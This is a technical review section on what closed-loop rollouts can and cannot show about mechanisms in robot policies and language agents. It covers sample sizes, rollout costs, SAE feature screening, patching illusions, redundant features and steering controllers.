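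By this standard, many reports of "no effect" are weaker than they sound. Grant and colleagues report that removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of combinations, depending on the policy. But even if all 20 rollouts succeed after a removal, the true success rate could still be as low as 84%. They also found that more fine-tuning data did not weaken activation injection, since all 54 episodes followed the recording at each of three amounts of data. If those episodes were independent, the result would rule out rates below 93%. However, they came from only nine pairs of tasks. Counting each pair as one trial, nine of nine rules out only rates below 70%.

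## What rollouts cost and how to choose which ones to run

In the example above, testing all 4,096 features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a strict correction took 2.8 million rollouts, almost seven times as many as Grant and colleagues ran in their whole study of six policies. Researchers therefore have to choose which edits to test, and the choice affects what they find.

### GPU time and robot time

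Grant and colleagues report using about 10,000 hours on A100 graphics processors (GPUs) for more than 420,000 rollouts and storing 7.1 terabytes of data, including 4.3 terabytes of recorded activations. That averages 86 seconds of GPU time per rollout, but the figure is rough because the total includes other work, such as training over 520 SAEs (Jin and colleagues needed a few GPU-hours for each of theirs). In addition, about 297,000 of the rollouts used GR00T, SmolVLA or X-VLA, which ran on consumer graphics cards. If the 10,000 hours cover only the A100s, the average for the other 142,000 or so rollouts is closer to 250 seconds, still including the SAE training.

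Rollouts with harmful edits take longer than average, because a failing robot usually keeps going until it reaches the step limit. In one pair of rollouts from Jin and colleagues, the unaltered $\pi_{0.5}$ finished in 97 steps, while the edited version ran to the limit of 220.

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) converts GPU time to dollars at $2.50 an hour for an H100, which is newer than the A100, and $1.50 for the less powerful A10. If the A100's price is between these, the 10,000 hours cost $15,000–25,000, or 4 to 6 cents per rollout.

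Rollouts on physical robots are limited more by time than by money, whereas researchers can speed up simulated rollouts by renting more GPUs. On the arm that Jin and colleagues used, a rollout lasted up to 10 seconds, plus 5 seconds to move the arm into its starting position. If someone then needs 45 seconds to put the objects back, each trial takes a minute, and comparing two conditions with 200 trials each takes nearly seven hours. Running 420,000 such trials on one arm would take more than three years of 40-hour weeks.

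### What language agents cost

The best public data on rollout costs come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs many agents on the same benchmarks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 rollouts for about $40,000, or $1.84 each. That is 30 to 50 times the estimate for a simulated robot rollout. The cost per rollout varies widely. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found that one programming task from SWE-bench Verified cost between $0.08 and $32.00 on HAL, depending on the agent and model.

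*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists more recent prices, retrieved in June 2026, for three models running in the same agent program, OpenHands. The ranges below run from the cheapest model to the most expensive.

| Benchmark | Tasks | One full run | Per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | $715–935 | $1.43–1.87 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 517 | $641–2,270 | $1.24–4.39 |
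| GAIA | 165 | $122–1,305 | $0.74–7.91 |
| Commit0 | 54 | $64–674 | $1.19–12.48 |

These prices are for a single run, and detecting small effects takes many runs. At the prices in the table, the 18 runs of SWE-bench Verified needed to detect a 2-point change cost roughly $13,000 to $17,000, and the 72 runs needed for a 1-point change cost $51,000 to $67,000. Hugging Face estimates that running everything on Princeton University's HAL eight times would cost about $320,000. The HAL site now lists 26,597 rollouts, and its team has paused adding new models.

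Published costs can also be wrong. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) recalculated HAL's costs from its records of how much text the models processed. The published cost of one run was $489.29, but the recalculated cost was $41.76. The published figure had mishandled the discount for text that a model has already processed.

Most of these prices are for API models, whose activations customers can't access. They apply directly to experiments that change an agent's messages or environment. To edit activations, outside researchers need a model with downloadable weights and pay for GPU time instead.

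### The price of testing every feature

The SAEs that Jin and colleagues trained on OpenVLA have 32,768 features each. Suppose a researcher removes every feature of one such SAE in turn and runs 10 rollouts on each of the 40 LIBERO tasks:

$$32{,}768 \times 40 \times 10 \approx 13.1 \text{ million rollouts}.$$

At 86 seconds each, that takes about 312,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $470,000 to $780,000, for one layer of one policy.

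Most of this compute would be wasted, because only 8% of the features at layer 31 were ever active in the rollouts that Jin and colleagues recorded. Removing an inactive feature changes nothing, since its strength is already zero. Testing only the active features, about 2,621 of them, takes about a million rollouts and 25,000 GPU-hours. Skipping the rest carries almost no risk, although a feature that was inactive in the recordings could become active in a new situation. It saves little where most features are active, as at layer 0 of OpenVLA, where 94% were.

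Even 25,000 GPU-hours would give only a coarse answer. Each feature gets 400 rollouts. With a baseline success rate of 68%, an equally large baseline sample and a Bonferroni correction for 2,621 tests, a feature has to lower success by about 17 points to have an 80% chance of detection. (This assumes independent rollouts, so the real figure is probably higher.)

Testing features one at a time also misses those that can compensate for each other's removal. In the vision-language part of $\pi_{0.5}$, Jin and colleagues found that removing any one of the features they tested made little difference. But removing 16 random active features at once at layer 0 cut success on the goal tasks from 97.8% to 8.0%. Testing all pairs is infeasible, because 2,621 features form 3.4 million pairs.

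### Ranking first and testing afterwards

The usual solution is screening, in which the researcher ranks all the features by a score computed from recorded activations, then tests only the highest-ranked ones in rollouts. Jin and colleagues compared three such scores.

Their main score looks for features whose activation changes at important moments. They picked out these moments from the path of the gripper, by finding the fewest points that reproduce the path closely when joined by straight lines. They then grouped similar moments from different rollouts into events, such as grasping or releasing an object. Around each moment $t$, they compared the feature's activation $\bar z$ with three shapes: a short pulse, a step up and a step down. The score for shape $q$ is

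$$s^{q} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{\delta=-5}^{5} \tilde q(\delta)\,\bar z_{t+\delta}\Big),$$

where $\tilde q$ is the shape after shifting it to average zero and scaling it to unit length. A feature that is constantly active scores zero, however strong it is. For each event in each rollout, they kept the average score of the best-fitting shape, then averaged over rollouts and events.

The other two scores were a feature's average activation near the events and over the whole task. As a baseline, they drew random features from the active ones that no score had selected. For each ranking and group of tasks, they removed the chosen features one at a time, five for OpenVLA and three for $\pi_{0.5}$. The table gives the average success rates.

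| Policy and layer | No edit | Changes at events | Active near events | Active over task | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ action expert, 0 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.7% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ action expert, 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 73.0% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ action expert, 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 88.3% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ action expert, 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

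On OpenVLA, the event score was clearly the best. Its three top-ranked features accounted for nearly all of the 19.2-point drop.

In the action expert of $\pi_{0.5}$, all three scores selected features that the policy needed to succeed, so the experiment can't show which score is best, though each did far better than random selection. The two scores based on average activation also selected about 94% of the same features, which made the experiment closer to a comparison of two scores than of three. A weaker edit that leaves some rollouts successful would be better for comparing the scores.

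For OpenVLA, the tests took up to 4,000 rollouts, plus 2,000 to record the activations. At 86 seconds per rollout, the total is about 140 GPU-hours, compared with 25,000 for testing every active feature.

A study's conclusions about SAE features can also depend on the score used to select them. Grant and colleagues selected some features of $\pi_{0.5}$ because they were more active in tasks involving a particular concept, and others because they tracked the robot's motor commands. On the object tasks, removing the first group left success at 93%, while removing the second lowered it by 14 points. A researcher who used only the concept score might have concluded that the features hardly affect success.

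### What a ranking misses

A score can detect only the kind of feature it was designed for. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their score depends on the gripper's motion, so it can miss events that don't change the gripper's path, such as an object slipping. The feature that raised the bowl by 6.1 cm was one of their random controls, so the ranking had missed it.

The result of the follow-up test also depends on how strong the edit is. In a separate comparison on OpenVLA, reducing the selected features by 40% instead of removing them gave a success rate of 72.5%, against 72.0% with no edit. A researcher who screened with this milder edit would have dismissed features of the kind that did the most damage when removed completely.

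The list of candidates also depends on the random seed used to train the SAE. When Jin and colleagues trained SAEs from different seeds, any two shared at most two of their top five features. The overall effect was more stable. With three different SAEs for the action expert, removing the top features lowered success on new starting states by 67 to 89 points on average. So the screen reliably finds features that matter, but a feature's absence from one list is weak evidence that it doesn't matter.

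The best way to measure what a screen misses is to test a random sample of the features it rejected. If the screen rejected $R$ features and $k$ of the $m$ sampled ones matter, it missed about $Rk/m$. If a researcher tests 60 of 2,600 rejected OpenVLA features and finds no effect in any of them, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the rejected features matter, but that could still be nearly 130 features. At 400 rollouts per feature, this check takes about 570 GPU-hours. If she does find apparent effects, she has to retest those features, since some will be false alarms.

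The random features in the table above are already a sample of this kind. Layer 17 of the action expert had twelve, three for each of four groups of tasks. Jin and colleagues report three averages over the four groups, one a loss of 23.4 points and the other two slight gains. A single feature would produce an average loss of about 24 points if it made every rollout in its group fail and the features in the other three groups did nothing. If that is what happened, one of the twelve rejected features was as important as the selected ones. The 95% interval for the share of such features is then about 1.5% to 35%, or roughly 15 to 350 of the 990 active features.

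### Gradients and saved states

Screening with recorded activations alone ignores what the rest of the network does with a feature. Patching each feature on recorded steps takes this into account, but needs a separate forward pass for every feature at every step. Attribution patching, the gradient approximation described earlier, is much cheaper. For the removal of feature $i$, it estimates the effect on a measure $M$ of the action as

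$$-z_i\, d_i^\top \nabla_h M.$$

One forward and one backward pass give the gradient $\nabla_h M$, which is enough to estimate the effect of every feature in the layer. For OpenVLA's 2,621 active features, this takes two passes per step instead of thousands.

The gradient approximation assumes that the response is linear, which may be why Wulff and Cangelosi found it so unreliable in $\pi_{0.5}$. A researcher should therefore compare it with real patching on a few dozen features before using gradients to reject the rest. Even if the two agree, they measure only the effect on the next action. A feature with a small effect on each action may still ruin an episode, and the gradient would rank it low.

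Saving states reduces the number of steps a researcher has to run. To test $K$ edits that start at step $t$ of a $T$-step episode, the researcher can run the first $t$ steps once and branch from there, which takes $t + K(T-t)$ steps instead of $KT$. For 20 edits at step 200 of 300, that is 2,200 steps instead of 6,000. Li and colleagues ran about 82,000 branched continuations. They replayed the recorded actions up to each branching point, which avoids most of the model's computation but still requires rerunning the environment.

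Branching can only test what an edit does from the branch point on. An edit that does its damage early in an episode, like the removals in GR00T, would look harmless if the branches started at step 200. All 20 branches also share one history, so they provide little evidence about how the edits would work in other episodes. Learned simulators can further reduce the compute needed for each step, but they introduce the errors described earlier.

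### Stopping early

The outcome of some rollouts is clear long before they end. Shi and colleagues trained two classifiers on past runs of other agents, one to predict success and the other to predict failure. The classifiers use signs such as repeated actions, error messages and test results. When either classifier is confident enough, the run stops and the classifier's prediction is recorded as the result. On SWE-bench Verified, this method stopped about 35% of runs early and saved 26% of the steps, and 95% of the predictions were correct. The agents' measured success rates changed by an average of 1.1 points. On two other benchmarks, the method saved 13% to 25% of steps.

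When testing an edit, the classifier's average error matters less than whether its error is the same with and without the edit. Suppose steering stops an agent from repeating itself but doesn't help it solve the task. A classifier that treats repetition as a sign of failure will predict fewer failures, so the steering will seem to work. Researchers can detect this bias by letting a random share of the runs they would have stopped continue to the end, in both conditions.

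With OpenVLA, the researcher can use a simpler rule and safely stop a run once the arm is stuck in place, because the model's failed rollouts often end that way.

Dropping whole candidates early saves more. The sequential tests described earlier do this for one comparison at a time. Successive halving does it for many candidates at once. It gives each one a small share of the budget, drops the worse half, and divides the next share among the rest. Srinivasan and Menzies tested this on HAL's records of 34 SWE-bench runs. The goal was to pick an agent that was within a price limit and statistically indistinguishable from the best one, at least 80% of the time. Successive halving met this goal at 6.6% of the cost of running everything. The goal was lenient, since the tests could not distinguish 40% of all pairs of runs. The advantage shrank when the method had to find the single best agent or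 when the cost of each task wasn't known in advance. With a tight budget, it could also drop candidates without trying them.

A researcher could start with 2,560 SAE features and 4 rollouts each, then in every round drop the half whose removal does the least harm and double the rollouts for each remaining feature. After eight rounds, 10 features remain, and the search has used about 82,000 rollouts, or 1,950 GPU-hours. The risk of dropping an important feature is highest in the first round. If nearly all the features are harmless to remove and the baseline success rate is 68%, a feature whose removal lowers success by 20 points has about a 22% chance of being eliminated after its first four rollouts, while one whose removal always causes failure will be kept. The method therefore suits a search for a few features with very strong effects, but it will lose many with moderate effects.

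A researcher can also save money by running fewer tasks. Ndzomga kept only those that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved, which cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and largely preserved the ranking of agents. The smaller set predicted the agents' actual scores much less reliably. Tasks of medium difficulty are useful for testing edits because success can move in either direction, whereas an edit can't lower success on a task that the agent always fails. But an edit may affect medium-difficulty tasks more than the others. If it lowers success by 20 points on those tasks, they make up half the benchmark, and the rest are unaffected, success over the whole benchmark falls by only 10 points.

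## What a changed rollout does and does not prove about a mechanism

Suppose that, over enough rollouts in an accurate simulator, editing a feature changes an agent's behavior far more than a matched control does. A researcher still has to work out what this proves about the mechanism. Grant and colleagues call rollouts their ground truth. The argument for doing so is that a claim about an agent's mechanism implies something about what the agent does, and agents act in closed loop, so closed-loop tests decide whether the claim is true.

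Only some claims about a mechanism imply a change in behavior. In the CoinRun study by Hilton and colleagues, the network briefly mistook a background shape for a coin, but the agent played on as before. The error was real, but counting successes and failures would never have revealed it. Even a claim that the agent uses a feature implies a change in behavior only with further assumptions, for example that the edit removes the intended feature and that nothing else in the network takes over its role. If the rollouts differ from the prediction, one of those assumptions may be false instead of the claim.

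The second step is true by definition, but some claims concern a single command. If a researcher claims that a feature pushes the next command to the left, a test on fixed inputs isolates the feature's effect better than a rollout, because after one step the edited and unedited agents no longer receive the same images.

The word "decide" in the third step is the weakest part of the argument. For a claim $C$, a rival explanation $R$ and a result $E$,

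$$\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(R \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid R)} \cdot \frac{P(C)}{P(R)}.$$

If the claim and its rival both predict that the edited robot will reach for the bowl in 90% of rollouts, observing that rate gives a likelihood ratio of about 1. Ten thousand more rollouts would measure the rate very precisely but still not help a researcher choose between the two explanations. Most objections to using rollouts as ground truth describe a rival that predicts the same behavior as the claim.

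### Unnatural activations and general damage

An edit may put the network into a state that it never reaches on its own, as the injections into $\pi_{0.5}$ did. The random-direction controls showed that an unusual state alone doesn't produce the recorded movement, but the policy may still choose its movements some other way without the edit.

General damage is an even easier way to change a rollout. Grant and colleagues found that setting the output of any one of X-VLA's 24 layers to zero reduced success to 0% in all four groups of LIBERO tasks, from baselines between 87.6% and 98.8%. If a drop in success were enough to locate a mechanism, every layer would contain the mechanism for every task. SmolVLA often still completed its tasks, with average success between 19.2% and 76.5%, but the two results aren't directly comparable because, as with the injections, the code for SmolVLA changed only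 part of what each layer passes on.

Matched controls and specific predictions deal with much of this problem. In the invented maze, for example, arrivals at the locked door were far more informative than failures. Controls and predictions help less when an edit produces exactly the predicted behavior through an unusual mechanism.

### A path that the model does not normally use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a tiny network in which this happens. It takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values and returns $x$:

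$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x.$$

The third value carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

Now suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in the activations from a run on 5, but only along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, just as it would be for an input of 5. Yet the patch did not change the third value, which normally carries the signal. Instead, it used the variation in the first value to change the second, which stays at 0 in every normal run.

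A random direction of equal size would usually fail to produce this result, so the standard control wouldn't expose the problem. Looking for unnatural activations wouldn't be enough either, because patching the third value, which is the right place, gives $(1, 0, 5)$, a state that also never occurs naturally.

The same thing can happen in a real language model. Makelov and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, so the correct next word is "Mary". They searched for directions that would make the model behave as if the two names had appeared in the other order. One search covered the neurons of an MLP (a block that processes each word position separately), and the other the residual stream (the running sum of all earlier layers' outputs). They then removed the part of each direction that cannot affect later computation.

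| What they patched | Preference for the right name removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction in the MLP had a large effect, but patching the whole layer, which contains that direction, did not. The layer's 3,072 neurons feed only 768 output values, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on later computation.

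Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that such directions are real facts about the network, which might compute $x$ as $x - x + x$, with two paths that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues had considered this reading and found it implausible, because it would require such a canceling pair in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating parts of a model. Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, since the MLP direction flipped at most 4.2% of answers. The counterargument is that several parts of a network often share a signal, so a part that shifts the preference by half can matter even if it doesn't flip the answer by itself.

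Their most technical objection is that the test for an illusion also rejects the correct direction in the tiny network. After they remove the disconnected part of the third value's direction, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. But they get 1.8 only because they leave the remaining vector shorter than unit length. If they rescale it to unit length, as the patching formula requires, patching gives 5. The illusory direction also gives 5 after the same steps, because a network with a single output has only one direction that can affect it. So the test can't distinguish the two directions in this example, with or without rescaling.

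An agent could complete whole episodes by a path of this kind, since the patch would work again at every step. Directions found by searching for the desired effect are the most likely to have this problem, because any path that produces the effect satisfies the search. The single direction that restored $\pi_{0.5}$'s task under a filler instruction is less suspect, because it was an average difference between recorded activations and it acted on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the problem less likely. A quick check is to patch the whole component as well. If one direction redirects the agent but the component containing it doesn't, the researcher has reason to doubt her account.

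### Storage, and mechanisms that behave alike

If an edit at layer 12 sends a robot's arm to the bowl, layer 12 can influence the choice, but the policy may normally make that choice somewhere else. Makelov and colleagues report a similar finding by Hase and colleagues in 2023, that researchers could change a fact a language model states by editing weights where the fact supposedly wasn't stored. These edits were rank-one, so they replaced a weight matrix $W$ with $W + ab^\top$. The layer then adds a multiple of the vector $a$ to its output whenever its input has a component along $b$. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction has an approximately equivalent edit of this form, so dormant paths could explain the 2023 finding.

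Two mechanisms may also respond identically to the same edit. One maze agent might store which wing has the exit, while another stores which wing has the locked door. If every maze has the exit in one wing and the locked door in the other, the agents behave alike, and reversing the stored value sends both to the wrong wing. A maze without a locked door would distinguish them. In statistics, identifiability is the question of whether the available data could ever single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues ask in the title of a 2025 paper whether mechanistic interpretability is identifiable. New environments and edits can rule out a rival explanation only if someone has thought of it and it predicts a different result.

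### When removing a feature does nothing

An edit that leaves the rollout unchanged is also hard to interpret. Grant and colleagues found that 92% of feature removals had no effect in OpenVLA-OFT, 82% in X-VLA, 59% in GR00T, 54% in $\pi_{0.5}$ and 28% in SmolVLA. They interpret this as a sign that the policies spread each concept redundantly over several features. The figures fit that explanation, but they would look the same if most of the removed features were irrelevant.

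Part of the difference between policies may also be statistical. If "no effect" means that the measured success rate didn't change, how often this happens depends on the policy's normal success rate. Two independent batches of 20 rollouts from an unedited policy have the same success rate about 31% of the time if the policy succeeds in 95% of rollouts, but only about 13% of the time if it succeeds in 67%, which is near SmolVLA's rate. Large effects are easier to compare. In most layers of the action-generating parts of $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T, at least 40% of removals lowered success by 50 percentage points or more. In the other three policies, the share was below 10% at almost every layer.

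Removing a feature can also have no effect because the feature was already inactive. These SAEs keep only the 64 strongest features at each position and set the rest to zero. A feature with a high average activation can still be zero at the positions that matter, so the researcher should record how often it was active during the edited rollouts.

A researcher can distinguish redundant features from irrelevant ones by removing them together. Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time normally, and still does when either feature A or feature B is removed, but succeeds only 35% of the time when both are removed. Then either feature may be enough on its own. If success stays at 90% without both, they probably don't matter for these tasks, unless a third feature does the same job. The researcher also needs a control that removes two other features of similar strength, because removing many features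 at once can ruin a policy even when they are chosen at random, as Jin and colleagues found in $\pi_{0.5}$.

Experiments on language models provide direct evidence that the effects of removing different components don't simply add up. GPT-2 Small has attention heads that promote the right name in the Mary and John task, and backup heads that compensate when the main ones are weakened. Erramilli (2026) removed many combinations of these heads in *ObserverBench*, a benchmark for estimates that guide interventions, and predicted the effects of combinations not yet tried. Adding up the separate effects gave an average error of 0.486, and allowing for interactions between groups of heads lowered it to 0.395. In Qwen2.5-7B, allowing for interactions lowered the error from 0.121 to 0.040 on a task that involves copying a word from earlier in the text.

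Interactions don't always matter, though. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) found that a simple sum, adjusted with a few measurements, explained 98.3% of the variation in how a set of edits affected refusals in Qwen2.5-7B, and that adding interaction terms didn't detectably improve the fit.

An agent can compensate for a removed feature by correcting its course. If a robot arm misses a cup and then reaches again, the episode succeeds and the removal looks harmless. Comparing the arm's first command after the edit with its command in the same situation without the edit would reveal the effect. A researcher who finds no change in success should make this comparison before concluding that the feature is unused.

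### Control without explanation

Steering an agent successfully is even weaker evidence for an explanation when a feedback controller sets the strength. Let $z_t$ be the measured height of a robot's arm and $z^*$ the desired height, and suppose each unit of steering raises the arm by $g$. If the controller steers with strength $K(z^* - z_t)$, then

$$z^* - z_{t+1} = (1 - Kg)(z^* - z_t).$$

The error shrinks whenever $Kg$ is between 0 and 2. With $Kg = 0.5$, an error of 8 cm becomes 4, then 2, then 1. The calculation depends only on how the arm responds, so the controller would reach its target whether the edited neurons encode "up", the weight of the object or a shelf that the arm has to avoid.

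The controller that Babu and colleagues attached to OpenVLA reads the measured height or speed in this way. They picked its ten neurons from those closest in meaning to six words: up, down, left, right, forward and backward. They used the same kind of motion neurons for both height and speed, and the controller sets all ten to the same value. Even perfect control would therefore be poor evidence that a particular neuron means "up". On LIBERO, the speed controller hardly changed the arm's average speed, which stayed far below the target of 30 cm/s.

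They also trained a second controller by trial and error, separately for each task, rewarding it for both speed and task success. Average success rose from 71.4% to 76.1%, but average speed stayed within 0.3 cm/s of the unsteered policy's in every group of tasks. The higher success rate therefore doesn't confirm the neurons' labels, because it evidently came from adjustments that had little to do with average speed.

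A controller can also fail while appearing to succeed, if it relies on an internal estimate instead of a physical measurement. Erramilli derives the true error after $T$ steps for a system in which all responses are linear:

$$e_T = r_T - m_0 - \rho\,(r_0 - r_T).$$

Here $r_0$ and $r_T$ are the errors measured with the estimate at the start and after $T$ steps. The starting mismatch $m_0$ is the true value minus the estimate, and $\rho$ is the relative difference between the true quantity's response to an edit and the estimate's.

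Suppose the target is 1, the estimate starts at 0 and the true value starts at 0.2. If the true value responds half as strongly as the estimate, $\rho$ is −0.5. When the estimate reaches 1, the true value has risen by 0.5 to 0.7, so the loop appears to have succeeded although the true value is still 0.3 below the target. Rollouts can expose this kind of failure if the researcher measures the true value independently.

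Erramilli tested the formula on small Transformers (the type of network behind most language models) trained to compute a number from two yes-or-no inputs. The loop edited their activations 15 times in a row. Although the networks aren't linear, the predicted errors correlated with the actual ones at 0.952. For some of the networks, the correct answer depended on whether both inputs were present. An estimate that included this combination lowered the total squared error by 29.0% compared with one that treated the inputs separately, and it helped in 11 of 12 networks. When the combination didn't matter, including it gave no reliable benefit. So a more accurate account can improve control, but the direction of the edits changed along with the estimate, and the experiment can't separate their contributions.

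The benchmark's effect-prediction tasks show that more accurate predictions don't always lead to better edits. The GPT-2 task was to choose heads whose removal would lower the model's preference for the right name by a set amount. Allowing for interactions between heads reduced the error in the predicted average effects by 18.8% compared with adding up the heads' separate effects. But the edits chosen with the better predictions missed the goal by only 0.1% less, a difference that could easily be chance. This is because an average doesn't show how an edit's effect varies across prompts. An edit that lowers the preference by 1 on every prompt has the same average effect as one that alternates between lowering it by 0 and by 2.

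Erramilli then trained an estimate to predict the average miss directly. On 512 new prompts, this reduced the average miss from 1.093 to 0.891, even though the distance between the chosen edits' average effects and the goal rose from 0.286 to 0.397. The estimate that best matched the average effect therefore did not choose the better edits.

An edit that reaches its goal may also change something else. In a small test model that tracks two hidden processes, Erramilli found that control could improve the target while moving another internal state it was supposed to leave alone. A rollout experiment that measures only task success would miss this side effect unless it made the task fail.

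### Networks with a known circuit

The other candidate for ground truth is a network whose mechanism researchers know because they built it. Tracr, for example, turns a short program into the weights of a Transformer. Researchers can then check an interpretability method's answers against the program. This lets them count how often the method finds mechanisms that aren't there or misses ones that are, which they can't do with rollouts of a trained policy.

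Such networks are simpler than trained policies, so a method that works on them may still fail on $\pi_{0.5}$. Knowing how a network was built also doesn't settle every question about how to describe it. In tests with Tracr, Erramilli found that whether interaction terms were needed depended on the coordinates used to describe the network. In the dispute over the three hidden values, both sides know every weight but still disagree about whether a pair of canceling paths is part of the mechanism. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating the hidden layer would make the illusory direction the one that carries the signal.

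The GPT-2 name circuit is an intermediate case. Researchers identified it through experiments on a trained model, so using it as an answer key assumes that those experiments were right. In *ObserverBench*'s small Transformers, the inputs and the correct formula are known, but training produced the weights.

A useful next experiment would combine the two kinds of ground truth. Someone could build a maze agent with a known goal variable, a backup copy and a dormant path, then give it to researchers who don't know the design and have them test their claims with rollouts. The control loop in *ObserverBench* comes close, but it runs through the network's activations rather than an environment.

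### Which claims rollouts can settle

Rollouts can be very good evidence about what an edited agent does under the tested conditions. How much that says about the mechanism depends on the claim:

| Claim | What rollouts can show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent needs this feature to succeed | Refute it, if success stays within a preset margin after removal | Whether the agent uses the feature when it is available |
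| Adding this direction is enough to send the agent to the bowl | Support it directly | Whether it also works in other scenes |
| The agent normally uses this direction to choose the bowl | Support it, if edits and controls give the predicted results | Whether the edit works by the usual path |
| The network stores the choice in this layer | Show that the layer can influence the choice | Where the network stores it |
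| The agent follows one algorithm and not another | Refute one, if the two predict different behavior | Any algorithm that predicts the same behavior |
| The activations contain the bowl's position | Very little if the agent doesn't use it | Whether the information is there, which a probe can test |

A failed prediction refutes a claim about a mechanism only if the edit worked as intended and the experiment was large enough to detect the predicted change. Requiring every mechanism to pass a rollout test is too strict, because a feature that the model uses can fail the test if a backup takes over when the feature is edited. Passing the test isn't enough either, because an edit can change behavior by activating a path that is normally dormant.
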